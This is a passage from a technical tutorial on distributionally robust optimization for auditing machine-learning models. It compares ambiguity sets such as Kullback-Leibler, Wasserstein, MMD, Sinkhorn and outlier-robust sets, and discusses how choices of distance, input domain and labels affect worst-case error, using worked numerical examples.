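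The example shows that the two measures can rank realistic changes in opposite orders and that the Wasserstein ranking can be the sensible one, but it can't show how often this happens. Gao and Kleywegt made the low-contrast copy by shifting grey levels, the kind of change that a transport distance measures well. A histogram also discards pixel positions, so the comparison concerns the grey levels within one photograph, not distances between whole images. A classifier takes whole images as inputs, and the ordinary pixel distance between them may match human judgement poorly.

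A constructed example can just as easily favour Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose that in the five-point example the probability of 1 falls to 0.1 and that of 5 rises to 0.3. The possible inputs are the same, and the model is still right on all of them. The Kullback-Leibler divergence from the nominal distribution is only about 0.05, but the order-1 Wasserstein distance is 0.4, because a probability of 0.1 moves four units. A Wasserstein ball wide enough to include this harmless change also includes distributions on which the model is wrong 30% of the time.

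## Choosing among sets that both move and reweight data

Suppose a clinic replaces its blood-pressure monitors and starts admitting older patients in the same year. The new monitors shift every reading slightly, and the older patients change how common each kind of record is. A Kullback-Leibler ball around the sample can represent the new mix of patients but not the new readings. A Wasserstein ball can represent both, but it measures the change in mix by how far younger patients' records would have to move to match older patients' records. Several other sets penalize the two changes separately or use a distance that covers both. They differ in which unseen inputs they allow and how much probability those inputs can receive.

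### Moving every input, then reweighting or replacing

The simplest combined set has two steps. Every data point may move by a distance of at most $a$, which produces an intermediate distribution $P'$. The auditor then changes the probabilities of $P'$:

$$\{Q : D(Q, P') \le r \ \text{ for some } P' \text{ with } W_\infty(P', \hat{P}_n) \le a\}$$

If $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the second step reweights the moved points. If $D$ is total variation, the second step can move up to a share $r$ of the probability to any points in the input domain.

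In the five-point example, a move of at most 1 can take the input 5 to 6, where the model fails, so the worst-case error is 20%. Reweighting within a Kullback-Leibler radius of 0.223 then raises the error to 50%, by the same calculation as for the model that was already wrong at 3. Replacing 10% of the probability instead raises it to 30%, because the worst case takes that 10% from correct inputs and puts it on a failing one.

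| Largest move | Error after moving | Then Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.223 | Then replacing 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 2 | 40% | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 70% |

With reweighting, every unseen input in the set lies within $a$ of a data point, and the error stays at zero until the moves reach a failure. This version suits audits where any record may be slightly off and the mix of records may also change, as in the clinic. Replacement suits systems that occasionally receive something unrelated to the audit data, such as a corrupted file sent to a spam filter. But replacement adds ten percentage points to the error in every row of the table, just as a total variation ball would. The auditor should therefore separately report the error after moving, since only that figure depends on where the model fails.

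The order of the steps doesn't matter when $a$ limits each move. Raising the weight of 5 to 0.5 and then moving it to 6 also gives an error of 50%. The order matters when all the moves share one transport budget, such as an order-1 budget of 0.2. If the moves come first, they carry 5 to 6 at its original weight of 0.2, and reweighting then raises the error to 50%. If the reweighting comes first, moving the heavier input uses more of the budget. The error then cannot exceed 20%, because every unit of probability that reaches a failure travels at least one unit of distance.

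Moving the data before reweighting, under a budget shared across points, also makes distance less effective at keeping remote inputs rare. With an order-1 budget of only 0.01, a model that fails only above one million has a worst-case error of about $10^{-8}$. A Kullback-Leibler step of radius 0.223 then raises the error to 1.7%, because the divergence grows only logarithmically with the factor by which a tiny probability is multiplied. An auditor who wants remote inputs to stay rare should limit how far each point can move or apply the transport budget after reweighting.

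### The Lévy-Prokhorov distance

The older Lévy-Prokhorov distance also combines moving points with replacing a share of them. It is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which some coupling of the two distributions moves at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability farther than $\varepsilon$. A ball of radius $\varepsilon$ in this distance is therefore the two-step set obtained by moving points up to $\varepsilon$ and replacing a share $\varepsilon$ of them.

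Using one number to limit both how far inputs can move and what share of them can be replaced makes the result depend on the units. In the example, a radius of 0.1 gives a worst-case error of 10%, all of it from replaced inputs, because no input is within 0.1 of a failure. If the auditor records the same inputs in tens, they become 0.1 to 0.5 and the model fails at 0.6. The same radius now lets 0.5 reach 0.6, and the worst-case error rises to 30%. It is better to set separate limits for the distance and the share.

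Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, give a formula for the worst case when a share $\varepsilon$ may be replaced and nothing else moves:

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{1-\varepsilon}[\ell] + \varepsilon \sup_x \ell(x)$$

Here CVaR is the conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst share $1-\varepsilon$ of the data. To include the moves, the auditor first replaces each input's loss with the highest loss within distance $a$. With $a = 1$, the five losses become 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The average over the worst 90% is $0.2/0.9$, or 22.2%, and the formula gives $0.9 \times 22.2\% + 0.1 \times 100\% = 30\%$.

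### Smoothed divergences and the statistical case for them

Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, also combine moving and reweighting, but for a statistical reason. The decision with the lowest average loss on a sample tends to have a higher true loss, partly because picking the lowest average favours decisions whose sample loss is low by chance. Liu and colleagues look for a set whose worst-case expected loss rarely falls below the true expected loss for any decision. They require the probability of even one such underestimate to shrink like $e^{-rN}$ as the sample size $N$ grows.

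Neither a plain f-divergence ball nor a plain Wasserstein ball works well for containing a continuous true distribution. An f-divergence ball around the sample contains such a distribution only if it contains every distribution. A Wasserstein ball can contain it at a moderate radius, but in $d > 2$ dimensions that radius shrinks only like $N^{-1/d}$ as the sample size $N$ grows. In ten dimensions, halving the radius takes about a thousand times as much data. Liu and colleagues point out that a set can give a valid bound on the loss without containing the true distribution, so a ball large enough to contain it is often larger than necessary.

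Their solution lets the sample move slightly before measuring the divergence. With a smoothing distance $\delta$, the condition for $Q$ to be in the set is

$$\min_{P' :\, W(P', \hat{P}_n) \le \delta} D_{KL}(P' \,\|\, Q) \le r$$

A Lévy-Prokhorov distance can replace $W$. The divergence is reverse Kullback-Leibler, with $Q$ as the second argument, because the reasoning concerns how likely $Q$ is to produce a sample like the observed one. Without smoothing, the divergence is infinite for a continuous $Q$, which gives each data point probability zero. Smoothing lets the sample spread out a little, so the divergence can be finite. For inputs in a compact domain, Liu and colleagues prove that the smoothed sets meet their requirement for any value of the smoothing parameter, and that the resulting bound is close to the smallest one that meets it. Plain Kullback-Leibler sets can fail the requirement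 even when the loss is continuous.

Reverse Kullback-Leibler balls include distributions that put probability on unseen inputs, however far those are from the training data, and smoothing only enlarges the balls. At radius 0.223, up to 20% of the probability can move to any inputs. At radius $\log(20)/5$, or about 0.6, the share is 45%. This equals the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate after five correct answers, because a model with that error rate gets five random inputs right with probability $e^{-5r} = 0.05$, where $r$ is the radius.

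If someone fixed the model before collecting the audit data, an ordinary confidence interval for its error rate is enough to account for sampling error. Smoothing is easier to justify when an auditor compares many models on the same data and recommends the best one, since that model may have scored well by chance. But the reason for smoothing is still sampling error, and the exponential guarantee doesn't cover a data source that changes after the audit.

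### One budget for moves and weights

Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, give each data point a weight as well as a position. All weights start at 1 and must average 1 afterwards. Moving input $x_i$ to $x$ and changing its weight to $w$ costs

$$\theta_1\, w\, d(x, x_i) + \theta_2\, f(w), \qquad \frac{1}{\theta_1} + \frac{1}{\theta_2} = 1$$

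The numbers $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ scale the penalties for transport and reweighting, and the average total penalty over the data must not exceed the radius $r$. For Kullback-Leibler divergence, $f(w) = w\log w - w + 1$. The transport term includes the new weight, so the penalty for moving a point is larger if the point gains probability.

Take $\theta_1 = \theta_2 = 2$ and $r = 1$ in the five-point example. The worst case moves only the input 5, to 6, and raises its probability to the $q$ that solves

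$$2q + 2\left[q\log\frac{q}{0.2} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.8}\right] = 1$$

This gives $q \approx 0.398$, so the worst-case error is about 40%. Transport uses about 0.80 of the budget and reweighting uses the other 0.20. With coefficients of 1 on transport and reweighting, the same budget would be 0.5. An order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5 gives an error of 35%, because after all the mass at 5 has moved, part of the mass at 4 must move two units. When reweighting is allowed, raising the weight of the point that has already moved uses less of the budget.

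The solution also gives each record's new position and weight. The input 5 moves to 6 and its weight rises to 1.99, while the other four inputs stay put and have a weight of 0.75. In general, each data point goes to the input with the best balance of loss and transport cost, and its weight grows exponentially with that balance. An auditor can therefore see whether a high worst-case risk comes from altered records, a different mix of records or both.

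If $\theta_1$ becomes infinite, moving is impossible, $\theta_2$ falls to 1, and the set becomes the Kullback-Leibler ball around the data. If $\theta_2$ becomes infinite, the weights are stuck at 1 and the set becomes the Wasserstein ball with ground cost $d$. To recover the f-divergences that admit unseen inputs, Blanchet and colleagues forbid all moves and add the input with the highest loss to the nominal distribution, with a weight of zero that the worst case can raise. By the paper's definition, the limit of $f(t)/t$ for Neyman chi-square is 1, so a Neyman ball can include unseen inputs. A table in the paper incorrectly lists this limit as infinite, which would exclude them.

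With finite penalty coefficients, every input in the domain can enter the set, but an input at distance $D$ from all the data can receive at most $r/(\theta_1 D)$ of the probability. With the coefficients above, the model that fails only above one million has a worst-case error of about $5 \times 10^{-7}$. This limit holds for any choice of $f$, even one whose divergence admits unseen inputs when used alone, because unseen inputs can enter this set only by transport.

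The unified set is the natural choice when an auditor expects both kinds of change and can say how they compare. With equal penalties, moving all the data by one unit counts as much as a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 1. That equivalence may be sensible if a unit is one standard deviation of the input, but absurd if it is one pixel value. If the auditor can't justify an equivalence, the two-step set with a separate limit on each step is easier to explain, because making less of one change doesn't allow more of the other.

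### Kernel distances

Some inputs have no obvious way of moving, such as molecules or pieces of text, but a function may still measure how similar two of them are. A kernel $k(x, y)$ is such a function. Fang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, describe the family of distances to which kernel distances belong. An integral probability metric compares the expected values of many test functions under two distributions and takes the largest gap. If the test functions are all those that change by at most one per unit of distance, it is the order-1 Wasserstein distance. If they are the unit ball of the function space that a kernel generates, it is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

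$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(Q, \hat{P}_n) = \mathbb{E}[k(X, X')] + \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(X, Y)]$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from $Q$, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are independent draws from the nominal distribution.

Suppose the kernel is never negative and $k(x, x) = 1$ for every input, which together imply that it never exceeds 1. Moving probability $m$ from the data to an unseen input $x$ changes the distribution by an MMD of

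$$m\sqrt{k(x, x) + \mathbb{E}[k(Y, Y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x, Y)]} \;\le\; m\sqrt{1 + 1 - 0} = m\sqrt{2}$$

where $Y$ and $Y'$ now follow the distribution of the probability that moved. At radius $r$, any input in the domain can therefore receive at least $r/\sqrt{2}$ of the probability, provided that share is at most 1. For a radius of 0.1, this is about 7%.

The widely used Gaussian kernel, $k(x, y) = \exp(-(x-y)^2/2s^2)$, has both properties. With a width of $s = 1$, moving probability $m$ from 5 to 6 produces a distribution at a kernel distance of $0.89m$ from the original. Moving it to 7 gives $1.32m$, to 8 gives $1.41m$, and to one million still gives $1.41m$ after rounding. Within about one kernel width, how far the probability moves matters, much as in a Wasserstein ball, but beyond three widths the ball behaves more like a total variation ball.

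The ball allows even more probability on remote inputs when that probability is spread among many of them. If the auditor takes a share $m$ from all five inputs in proportion and spreads it over many remote inputs that are far from one another, the MMD approaches $0.65m$. A ball of radius 0.1 therefore includes distributions with about 15% of their probability on remote inputs, so the model that fails only above one million has a worst-case error of at least about 15%. If the loss grows without limit on an unbounded domain, the worst-case risk is infinite at every positive radius.

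An MMD ball is useful when the kernel encodes a similarity that the auditor trusts and the kernel's width is comparable to the changes under study. These conditions are hard to meet with raw pixel distance. With a width of 1,000 pixel units, two CIFAR-10 images at the average distance of 4,838 have a kernel value of about 0.00001, so the kernel rates another ordinary photograph as almost as dissimilar as random noise.

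### Sinkhorn balls and their reference measure

A Sinkhorn ball adds an entropy penalty to the transport cost. The penalty spreads the moved probability out, so the worst case is usually a cloud of inputs around each data point instead of a few isolated ones. Blanchet and colleagues define the discrepancy as

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[d(X, Y)] + \tau\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \eta \otimes \hat{P}_n)$$

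where $\pi$ is a coupling in which $X$ follows the candidate distribution and $Y$ the nominal one. The number $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\tau = 0$, the discrepancy is the ordinary transport cost. The reference measure $\eta$ is a distribution over inputs that the auditor chooses.

Every distribution in the ball must be absolutely continuous with respect to $\eta$. If $\eta$ is the sample, no distribution in the ball can give probability to an unseen input. If $\eta$ is uniform from 0 to 5.5, the worst-case error in the five-point example is zero at every radius, because 6 lies outside that range. If $\eta$ has a density, the ball contains only continuous distributions and so excludes the sample at its centre.

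Blanchet and colleagues use an equivalent description that is easier to work with. They first replace each data point with a blur, in which an input's probability is proportional to $\exp(-d/\tau)$ times its probability under $\eta$. The ball contains the distributions made by reweighting the inputs inside each blur, within a shared Kullback-Leibler budget, while keeping each blur's total probability at $1/n$. This is close to the Kullback-Leibler ball around a smoothed sample, except that probability cannot move from one data point's blur to another's.

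For the five points, the cost is squared distance, $\tau = 0.5$, and the reference is uniform from −100 to 100. Each blur is then practically a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 0.1 nats available for reweighting, the worst-case error is 5.7%, slightly below the 6.0% for the Kullback-Leibler ball around the smoothed sample.

The radius can mislead here. The blurs use about 2.54 of it, so the ball is empty at any smaller radius, and a radius of about 2.59 leaves the 0.1 nats. If the reference measure extended twice as far, the blurs would use about 0.35 more, even though the inputs near the data would be the same. An auditor should report the remaining budget along with the radius, the penalty and the reference measure.

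Sinkhorn balls suit an audit in which isolated worst-case inputs would be implausible and the auditor has a defensible reference $\eta$, such as the operating range of a sensor or a generative model of realistic inputs. The reference needs the same scrutiny as the centre of a Kullback-Leibler ball, because an unseen input that $\eta$ makes very unlikely is heavily penalised even if it lies close to the data.

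### Targeted integral probability metrics

The sets so far limit how far a distribution can differ from the data, and the worst-case loss follows. In May 2026, Fang and colleagues proposed limiting the loss directly. Their set contains every distribution $Q$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(z, X)] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}_n}[\ell(z, X)] \le u \ \text{ for every decision } z, \qquad \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\|X\|^2\big] \le \Omega$$

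This metric's test functions are the losses of the decisions available to the optimiser. The condition is one-sided, so it doesn't exclude distributions under which the losses decrease.

This design helps an optimiser because the allowance $u$ can shrink roughly like $1/\sqrt{N}$ in any number of dimensions, if each decision's average loss concentrates around its true value. Halving $u$ then takes about four times as much data. Fang and colleagues extend the guarantee to heavy-tailed, sequential, corrupted and incomplete data.

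The same design makes the result of auditing a fixed model nearly circular. The set is defined so that, if the model is one of the permitted decisions, its worst-case loss can exceed its measured loss by at most $u$. In the five-point example, with $u = 0.1$, $\Omega = 12$ and no other decisions, the worst-case error is 10%, which is the value the auditor chose for $u$.

Distributions in the set can include unseen inputs, and only the second condition restricts these inputs by position. An input of size $D$ can receive at most $\Omega/D^2$ of the probability, so the model that fails only above one million has a worst-case error of about $10^{-11}$. But $D$ is the distance from zero, not from the data, so recording temperatures in kelvins instead of degrees Celsius would change which distributions satisfy the condition for a given $\Omega$.

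An auditor comparing several models might use a targeted set, with its allowance calibrated from the data, to express the statistical uncertainty in the comparison. A targeted set is a poor choice for testing whether one model fails on new inputs.

### When the audit data are corrupted

So far we have assumed that the audit data accurately record a source that may later change. But the data may also contain false records, such as wrong labels, faulty sensor readings or entries inserted to influence the audit. *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, by Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, covers both problems. The true distribution first undergoes a small Wasserstein shift, and then an adversary replaces up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the result with arbitrary data.

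To reverse this process, they define a distance that ignores the most expensive share of the transport:

$$W_p^{\varepsilon}(\hat{P}_n, Q) = \inf_{\mathrm{TV}(P', \hat{P}_n) \le \varepsilon} W_p(P', Q)$$

The ambiguity set contains every distribution that is within a radius $\rho$ in this distance and belongs to a class $\mathcal{G}$ of distributions with limited moments, such as those with bounded covariance. Nietert and colleagues note that the auditor can apply the replacement to either distribution with the same result. Without $\mathcal{G}$, the set is the replacement version of the two-step set, but with a transport budget shared across all moves instead of a limit on each move.

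In the five-point example, take order 1, $\rho = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and let $\mathcal{G}$ contain the distributions whose average squared distance from 3 is at most 3.5. The worst case for the model that fails at 6 uses the budget to move 5 to 6 and the replacement to move half the probability of 1 to 6, giving an error of 30%. For the model that fails only above one million, the moment limit keeps the error below $4 \times 10^{-12}$, compared with 10% without the limit. For computation, Nietert and colleagues switch to a one-sided distance that allows a share of the data to be deleted without adding anything in its place. At the same settings, the model that fails at 6 then has a worst-case error of 20%.

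Li and colleagues show that without the moment class, the worst-case squared loss is infinite when the Wasserstein order is below 2. This happens because the replaced share can go to inputs at any distance, and squared loss grows faster than the transport cost. Their formula for replacement implies that without a moment limit, any unbounded loss makes the worst case infinite, whatever the order, because the formula's last term is $\varepsilon$ times the highest loss in the domain.

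Li and colleagues regard the moment limit as a computational aid that isn't intrinsic to the set, but Nietert and colleagues include it in their general definition and call such assumptions necessary for meaningful guarantees. A limit on the second moment keeps the expected squared distance from any fixed point finite, so the infinite worst case does not apply to the set Nietert and colleagues propose. An error rate can't exceed 100% with or without the limit, but an auditor of a regression model needs to check that the software enforces it.

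The other objection applies with or without the limit. The worst case over an outlier-robust set keeps suspicious records that raise the error, though an auditor may expect the set to discount them. Suppose the model is right at 3 but the label there is wrong, so the record counts as a failure and the measured error is 20%. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and no transport, the set contains a distribution with the true error of zero. But its worst-case error is 40%, because the worst case keeps the false failure and replaces correct answers with more failures.

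Li and colleagues therefore separate corruption that happened before the analysis from shifts that come after it. They estimate the quantities they need with methods that withstand corrupted records, then allow for a Wasserstein shift from the clean distribution. For models that predict from a weighted sum of the inputs, with suitable convex losses and bounded covariance, the error is of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ in any number of dimensions. Nietert and colleagues have a more general bound that grows like $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ in $d$ dimensions, and they prove that it cannot be improved in general. The two results are compatible because a weighted sum uses only one direction of the data, and Nietert and colleagues also obtain smaller bounds when the loss depends on few directions. Neither result provides a ready-made way to clean the data when auditing a finished neural network.

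Deleting the records with the highest losses isn't safe. Li and colleagues analyse DORO, a method that does this repeatedly during training. In their counterexample, the false records sit together at an ordinary distance from the centre and pull the initial estimate towards themselves. DORO then discards genuine records on the far side, which moves the estimate closer to the false ones. Deletion does more direct harm in an audit, because the records with the highest losses include the model's real failures. It is better to check suspicious records against their source, and to use an outlier-robust set only if some corruption probably remains and the auditor can justify limits on the share of corrupted records and on the moments.

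### Comparing the sets

The table shows the error each set gives on the five points, first with the model that fails at 6 and then with one that fails only above one million. The radii are in different units, so a larger error in one row does not mean that set is stricter. The gap between the two errors in a row shows how much the set takes distance into account.

| Set and settings | Unseen inputs it can contain | Error if the model fails at 6 | Error if it fails above one million | When to choose it |
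|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.223 | None | 0 | 0 | Only the mix of recorded inputs may change |
| Total variation, radius 0.1 | Any, up to 10% in total | 10% | 10% | A small share of inputs could be anything |
| Wasserstein, order 1, radius 0.2 | Any, with a share that falls with distance | 20% | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | Inputs may change, and distance is meaningful |
| Moves up to 1, then Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.223 | Those within 1 of the data | 50% | 0 | Every record may drift, and the mix may change |
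| Moves up to 1, then replacing 10% (Lévy-Prokhorov type) | Any, but at most 10% beyond distance 1 | 30% | 10% | Records may drift, and a few could be anything |
| Smoothed reverse Kullback-Leibler, radius 0.223 | Any, at least 20% in total | At least 20% | At least 20% | Many models compete on the same sample |
| Unified transport, both prices 2, radius 1 | Any, with a share that falls with distance | 40% | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | Both changes matter, and the auditor can price them |
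| MMD, Gaussian kernel of width 1, radius 0.1 | Any, with little effect of distance beyond three widths | At least 15% | At least 15% | A trusted similarity function exists |
| Sinkhorn, blur 0.5, 0.1 nats, reference from −100 to 100 | Those the reference measure covers | 5.7% | 0 | A realistic reference exists, and isolated inputs are implausible |
| Targeted metric, $u = 0.1$, $\Omega = 12$ | Any, within the allowance and the moment limit | 10% | About $10^{-11}$ | Statistical comparison of several models |
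| Outlier-robust Wasserstein, order 1, $\rho = 0.2$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Any, within the moment limit | 30% | Below $4 \times 10^{-12}$ | Some audit records are probably false |

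## Setting the distance, the input domain and the radius

An ambiguity set that covers unseen inputs may still allow almost no probability on the ones that concern the auditor. In a Wasserstein ball, the maximum probability an input can receive falls with its distance from the data, so the worst case depends on how the auditor measures distance. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes the radius as expressed in the geometry of the data space, so a radius of 0.2 has no meaning until the auditor has chosen a ground cost.

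In the five-point example, suppose the auditor allows only positive inputs and measures the distance between two inputs as the difference between their logarithms, as people often do with incomes. The distance from 5 to 6 is then 0.18 instead of 1, and the distance from 5 to one million is 12.2 instead of 999,995. With the same data and models, at order 1 and radius 0.2, the worst-case error rises from 20% to 52% for the model that fails at 6, and from about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ to 1.6% for the model that fails only above one million.

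### What each distance treats as near

The auditor has a lot of freedom in choosing the distance. *Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) allows any non-negative transport cost that is zero between identical inputs and meets a mild continuity condition. The cost may be infinite for some moves between inputs, and it need not satisfy the usual rules for a distance, such as being the same in both directions.

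A useful distance between records is small for plausible changes that preserve the correct answer and large for changes that alter what the record means. Every common choice misjudges some of these changes.

| Distance | Harmless change with a high price | Harmful change with a low price |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Brightening a whole photograph slightly | Erasing a small mole from a photograph of skin |
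| Learned features | Rain, if the network overreacts to it | A different object that the network can't tell from the original |
| Mixed cost for tables | A hospital renames a ward | Systolic blood pressure falls from 90 to 70 |
| Edit distance for text | "High blood pressure" becomes "hypertension" | "Now stable" becomes "not stable" |
| Embedding distance for text | The same message in a language the embedding model handles badly | A dose of 5 mg becomes 50 mg |

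A photograph in the CIFAR-10 format has 3,072 colour values between 0 and 255. Brightening all of them by 20 moves the photograph a Euclidean distance of $20\sqrt{3072} \approx 1{,}109$. Changing every colour value in a three-by-three-pixel spot by 100 moves it only $100\sqrt{27} \approx 520$, even if the spot is the mole a doctor needs to see.

If the auditor expects a new camera that brightens every photograph by 20, an order-1 ball needs a radius of about 1,109 to contain that shift. The same ball also contains distributions in which every photograph loses a spot, and others in which unrelated photographs at the average distance of 4,838 replace 23% of the originals. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu, 2026) describes this problem more generally. When the transport cost is a poor match for the real uncertainty,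 the radius has to grow until the set covers the true distribution, and the set then includes many implausible distributions.

Tables mix numbers with categories, so their cost is usually a sum. Suppose ages in a clinic's records have a standard deviation of 15 years and systolic blood pressures one of 20 mmHg. A simple cost is

$$\frac{|\text{change in age}|}{15} + \frac{|\text{change in pressure}|}{20} + w \cdot [\text{ward differs}]$$

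where the bracket is 1 if the ward changes and 0 otherwise. The weight $w$ has a direct meaning, because in an order-1 ball at most a share $r/w$ of the records can change ward. With $w = 2$ and a radius of 0.2, that is 10%. But renaming a ward then costs as much as making all its patients 30 years older, so the auditor should match up the codes first. Dividing by the standard deviation has its own weakness. A fall from 90 to 70 mmHg costs the same as a fall from 130 to 110, although the first may be a sign of shock.

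*TPO* (2026), which trains language models on human preferences, treats groups of data the same way as the wards. The groups have no natural geometry, so it places any two different groups one unit apart.

The edit distance between two texts is the smallest number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The phrases "now stable" and "not stable" are one edit apart, while "high blood pressure" and "hypertension" are at least seven apart because their lengths differ by seven. An embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, can place the two medical terms close together. It may also place two prescriptions close together when only the dose differs, since they share a subject and nearly all their words. An auditor can test a proposed text distance with little effort by writing a few dozen pairs with harmless differences and a few dozen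 with differences that matter, then checking whether the harmless pairs are closer together.

Even the choice of norm can matter. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reports test accuracies of 56.4%, 68.9% and 71.3% for robustly trained logistic regression under three different norms, while results for linear regression hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the three cost functions also differed in scale and only one was squared.

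### Distances learned from data

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, defined the ground cost on learned features instead of pixels. They wanted to train image models on a single source that would also work in unfamiliar conditions, such as new weather. Pixel distance was unsuitable because a realistic change, such as adding colour to a grey image, alters many pixels. They relied on earlier evidence that distances between a large network's internal representations tend to follow differences in meaning. Their cost is half the squared distance between the outputs of the network's last hidden layer for the two inputs.

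Volpi and colleagues search for altered images much as Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi do, with a fixed penalty on distance, but add the results of each round to the training data. This improved performance on unfamiliar digit datasets and on street scenes in other seasons and weather. They did not know in advance how large the radius should be, so they trained several models with different distance penalties and used the most confident one for each new input.

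They took the features from the model they were training. In an audit, that choice can hide failures. The loss depends on an input only through its features. If every combination of features is reachable from some input, as two of their theorems assume, the worst case depends only on the last layer and the features of the audit data. The result then doesn't reflect any bad reaction to rain or blur in the earlier layers. A network that overreacts to rain also places rainy photographs far from dry ones in feature space, so the distributions in the ball can give rainy photographs only a small probability.

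The units of a feature distance are arbitrary too. In many networks, multiplying the last hidden layer's outputs by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but makes every squared distance between those outputs 100 times larger. An auditor who wants a feature distance should compute it with a separate network and use that same network for every model being compared.

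Later work disagrees about how much change a feature distance permits. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that constraining this distance severely limits how far new examples can move from the source. *AdvST* (2023) adopts a feature distance because images that differ greatly in style may still be close in feature space. Both can be right, since the amount of change permitted depends on which differences the network learned to ignore.

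More recent methods learn the transport cost. *Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) considers sets that all contain the true distribution with high probability and picks the one with the lowest worst-case loss. *Distributionally Robust Control with End-to-End Statistically Guaranteed Metric Learning* (2025) gives each direction its own weight in the transport cost and tunes the weights on the resulting controller's performance. This makes sense for someone choosing a decision, but an auditor who did the same would be choosing the distance that makes the model look best. The auditor should therefore fix the transport cost before computing any worst case.

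The method of Zhou and colleagues, published in October 2026, is easier to adapt because it learns from prediction errors instead of the final loss. It takes a model that predicts a distribution for a quantity such as the number of power outages, and checks on held-out data how often the outcomes fall below each predicted quantile. It then finds a map that corrects the predictions and applies it to every distribution in the set. Suppose the predictions have the right centre but half the true spread. The map moves every outcome twice as far from the centre. This widens the nominal distribution, and a move of two units now adds as much to the distance between distributions as a move of one unit did before.

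In simulations and an application to power outages, this led to better decisions than Wasserstein methods that kept or refitted the original model, especially when refitting could not remove the error. The closed-form map and the guarantees apply to a single numerical outcome in a bounded range. The correction can reflect only errors visible in the held-out data, so a future change in the source still needs a separate allowance.

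### Ruling out impossible records

An auditor can exclude a record from the domain, which rules it out as a destination for every input, or give a particular move an infinite cost, which rules out only that move. A record whose systolic pressure is below its diastolic pressure is invalid whatever input it came from, so it belongs outside the domain. Blood group O is a valid value, but a patient with group A can't acquire it, so the change from A to O should have an infinite cost. A cost can also be infinite in only one direction. For example, if the audit concerns the same patients five years later, ages may rise but not fall.

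If an infinite cost prevents records from changing blood group, every distribution in the ball has exactly the same share of each blood group as the data. Similarly, an auditor who gives changes of age an infinite cost because a patient's age is fixed also rules out an influx of older patients. To include that influx, the auditor needs a set that also permits reweighting.

*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* recommends a set rich enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence, yet small enough to exclude pathological ones. Choosing the wrong input domain can defeat either aim. In the five-point example, suppose the input is the number of items in an order, which must be a whole number of at least 1, and the model also fails at 0.5 and below. The ball has order 1 and radius 0.2.

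| Declared domain | Worst-case error | Where the failures are |
|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 1 to 5 | 0 | None |
| Whole numbers from 1 upwards | 20% | All at 6 |
| All real numbers | 30% | 20% at 0.5, 10% at 6 |

The narrow domain again hides the failure at 6. The wide domain overstates the error and draws attention away from that failure, because moving 1 to 0.5 uses half the budget, which is less than moving 5 to 6 uses. A team that fixed the model's behaviour at 0.5 would be correcting it for an input that never occurs.

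The auditor can check whether the input domain is too narrow by running records from other sites or earlier years through its rules and looking at every record they reject. The auditor can check whether the domain is too wide by showing the worst-case inputs to someone who knows the data and asking which ones could not exist.

### The right answer for an input nobody has labelled

A moved input has no recorded correct label. Most methods avoid this problem by forbidding label changes. Volpi and colleagues give label changes an infinite transport cost, so each altered image keeps its original label. The share of each class then also stays fixed, so the ambiguity set excludes distributions in which a rare diagnosis becomes more common.

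The label an input keeps when it moves can be badly wrong. Suppose that in the five-point example the right answer is "low" below 6 and "high" from 6 upwards, and that the earlier model, which fails at 6, always answers "low". If the input 5 moves to 6 and keeps the label "low", the audit counts this model's answer as correct, and its worst-case error is zero at every radius. A perfect model, which switches to "high" at 6, would have a worst-case error of 20% at radius 0.2, so the audit would rank it below the wrong model.

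Keeping the label is reasonable when the change can't affect the answer, as with a little background noise in a recording of clear speech. It fails in several other situations:

- The move crosses a real boundary between classes, such as the one between a 3 and an 8.
- The answer is a quantity that depends on the input. If a model recommends a dose by body weight, moving the weight from 70 to 80 kg should move the correct dose as well.
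- The rule itself changes. When a company decides that a certain kind of newsletter now counts as spam, the messages stay the same and only their labels change.
- No label fits, as for a handwritten digit given to a classifier of photographs.

*AdvST* assigns an infinite cost to images whose true label changes under a transformation. This rule is right, but applying it requires knowing when the label has changed. If a formula or simulator gives the true label, the auditor can calculate it for each moved input. Otherwise, people have to label at least the moved inputs that contribute most to the worst case.

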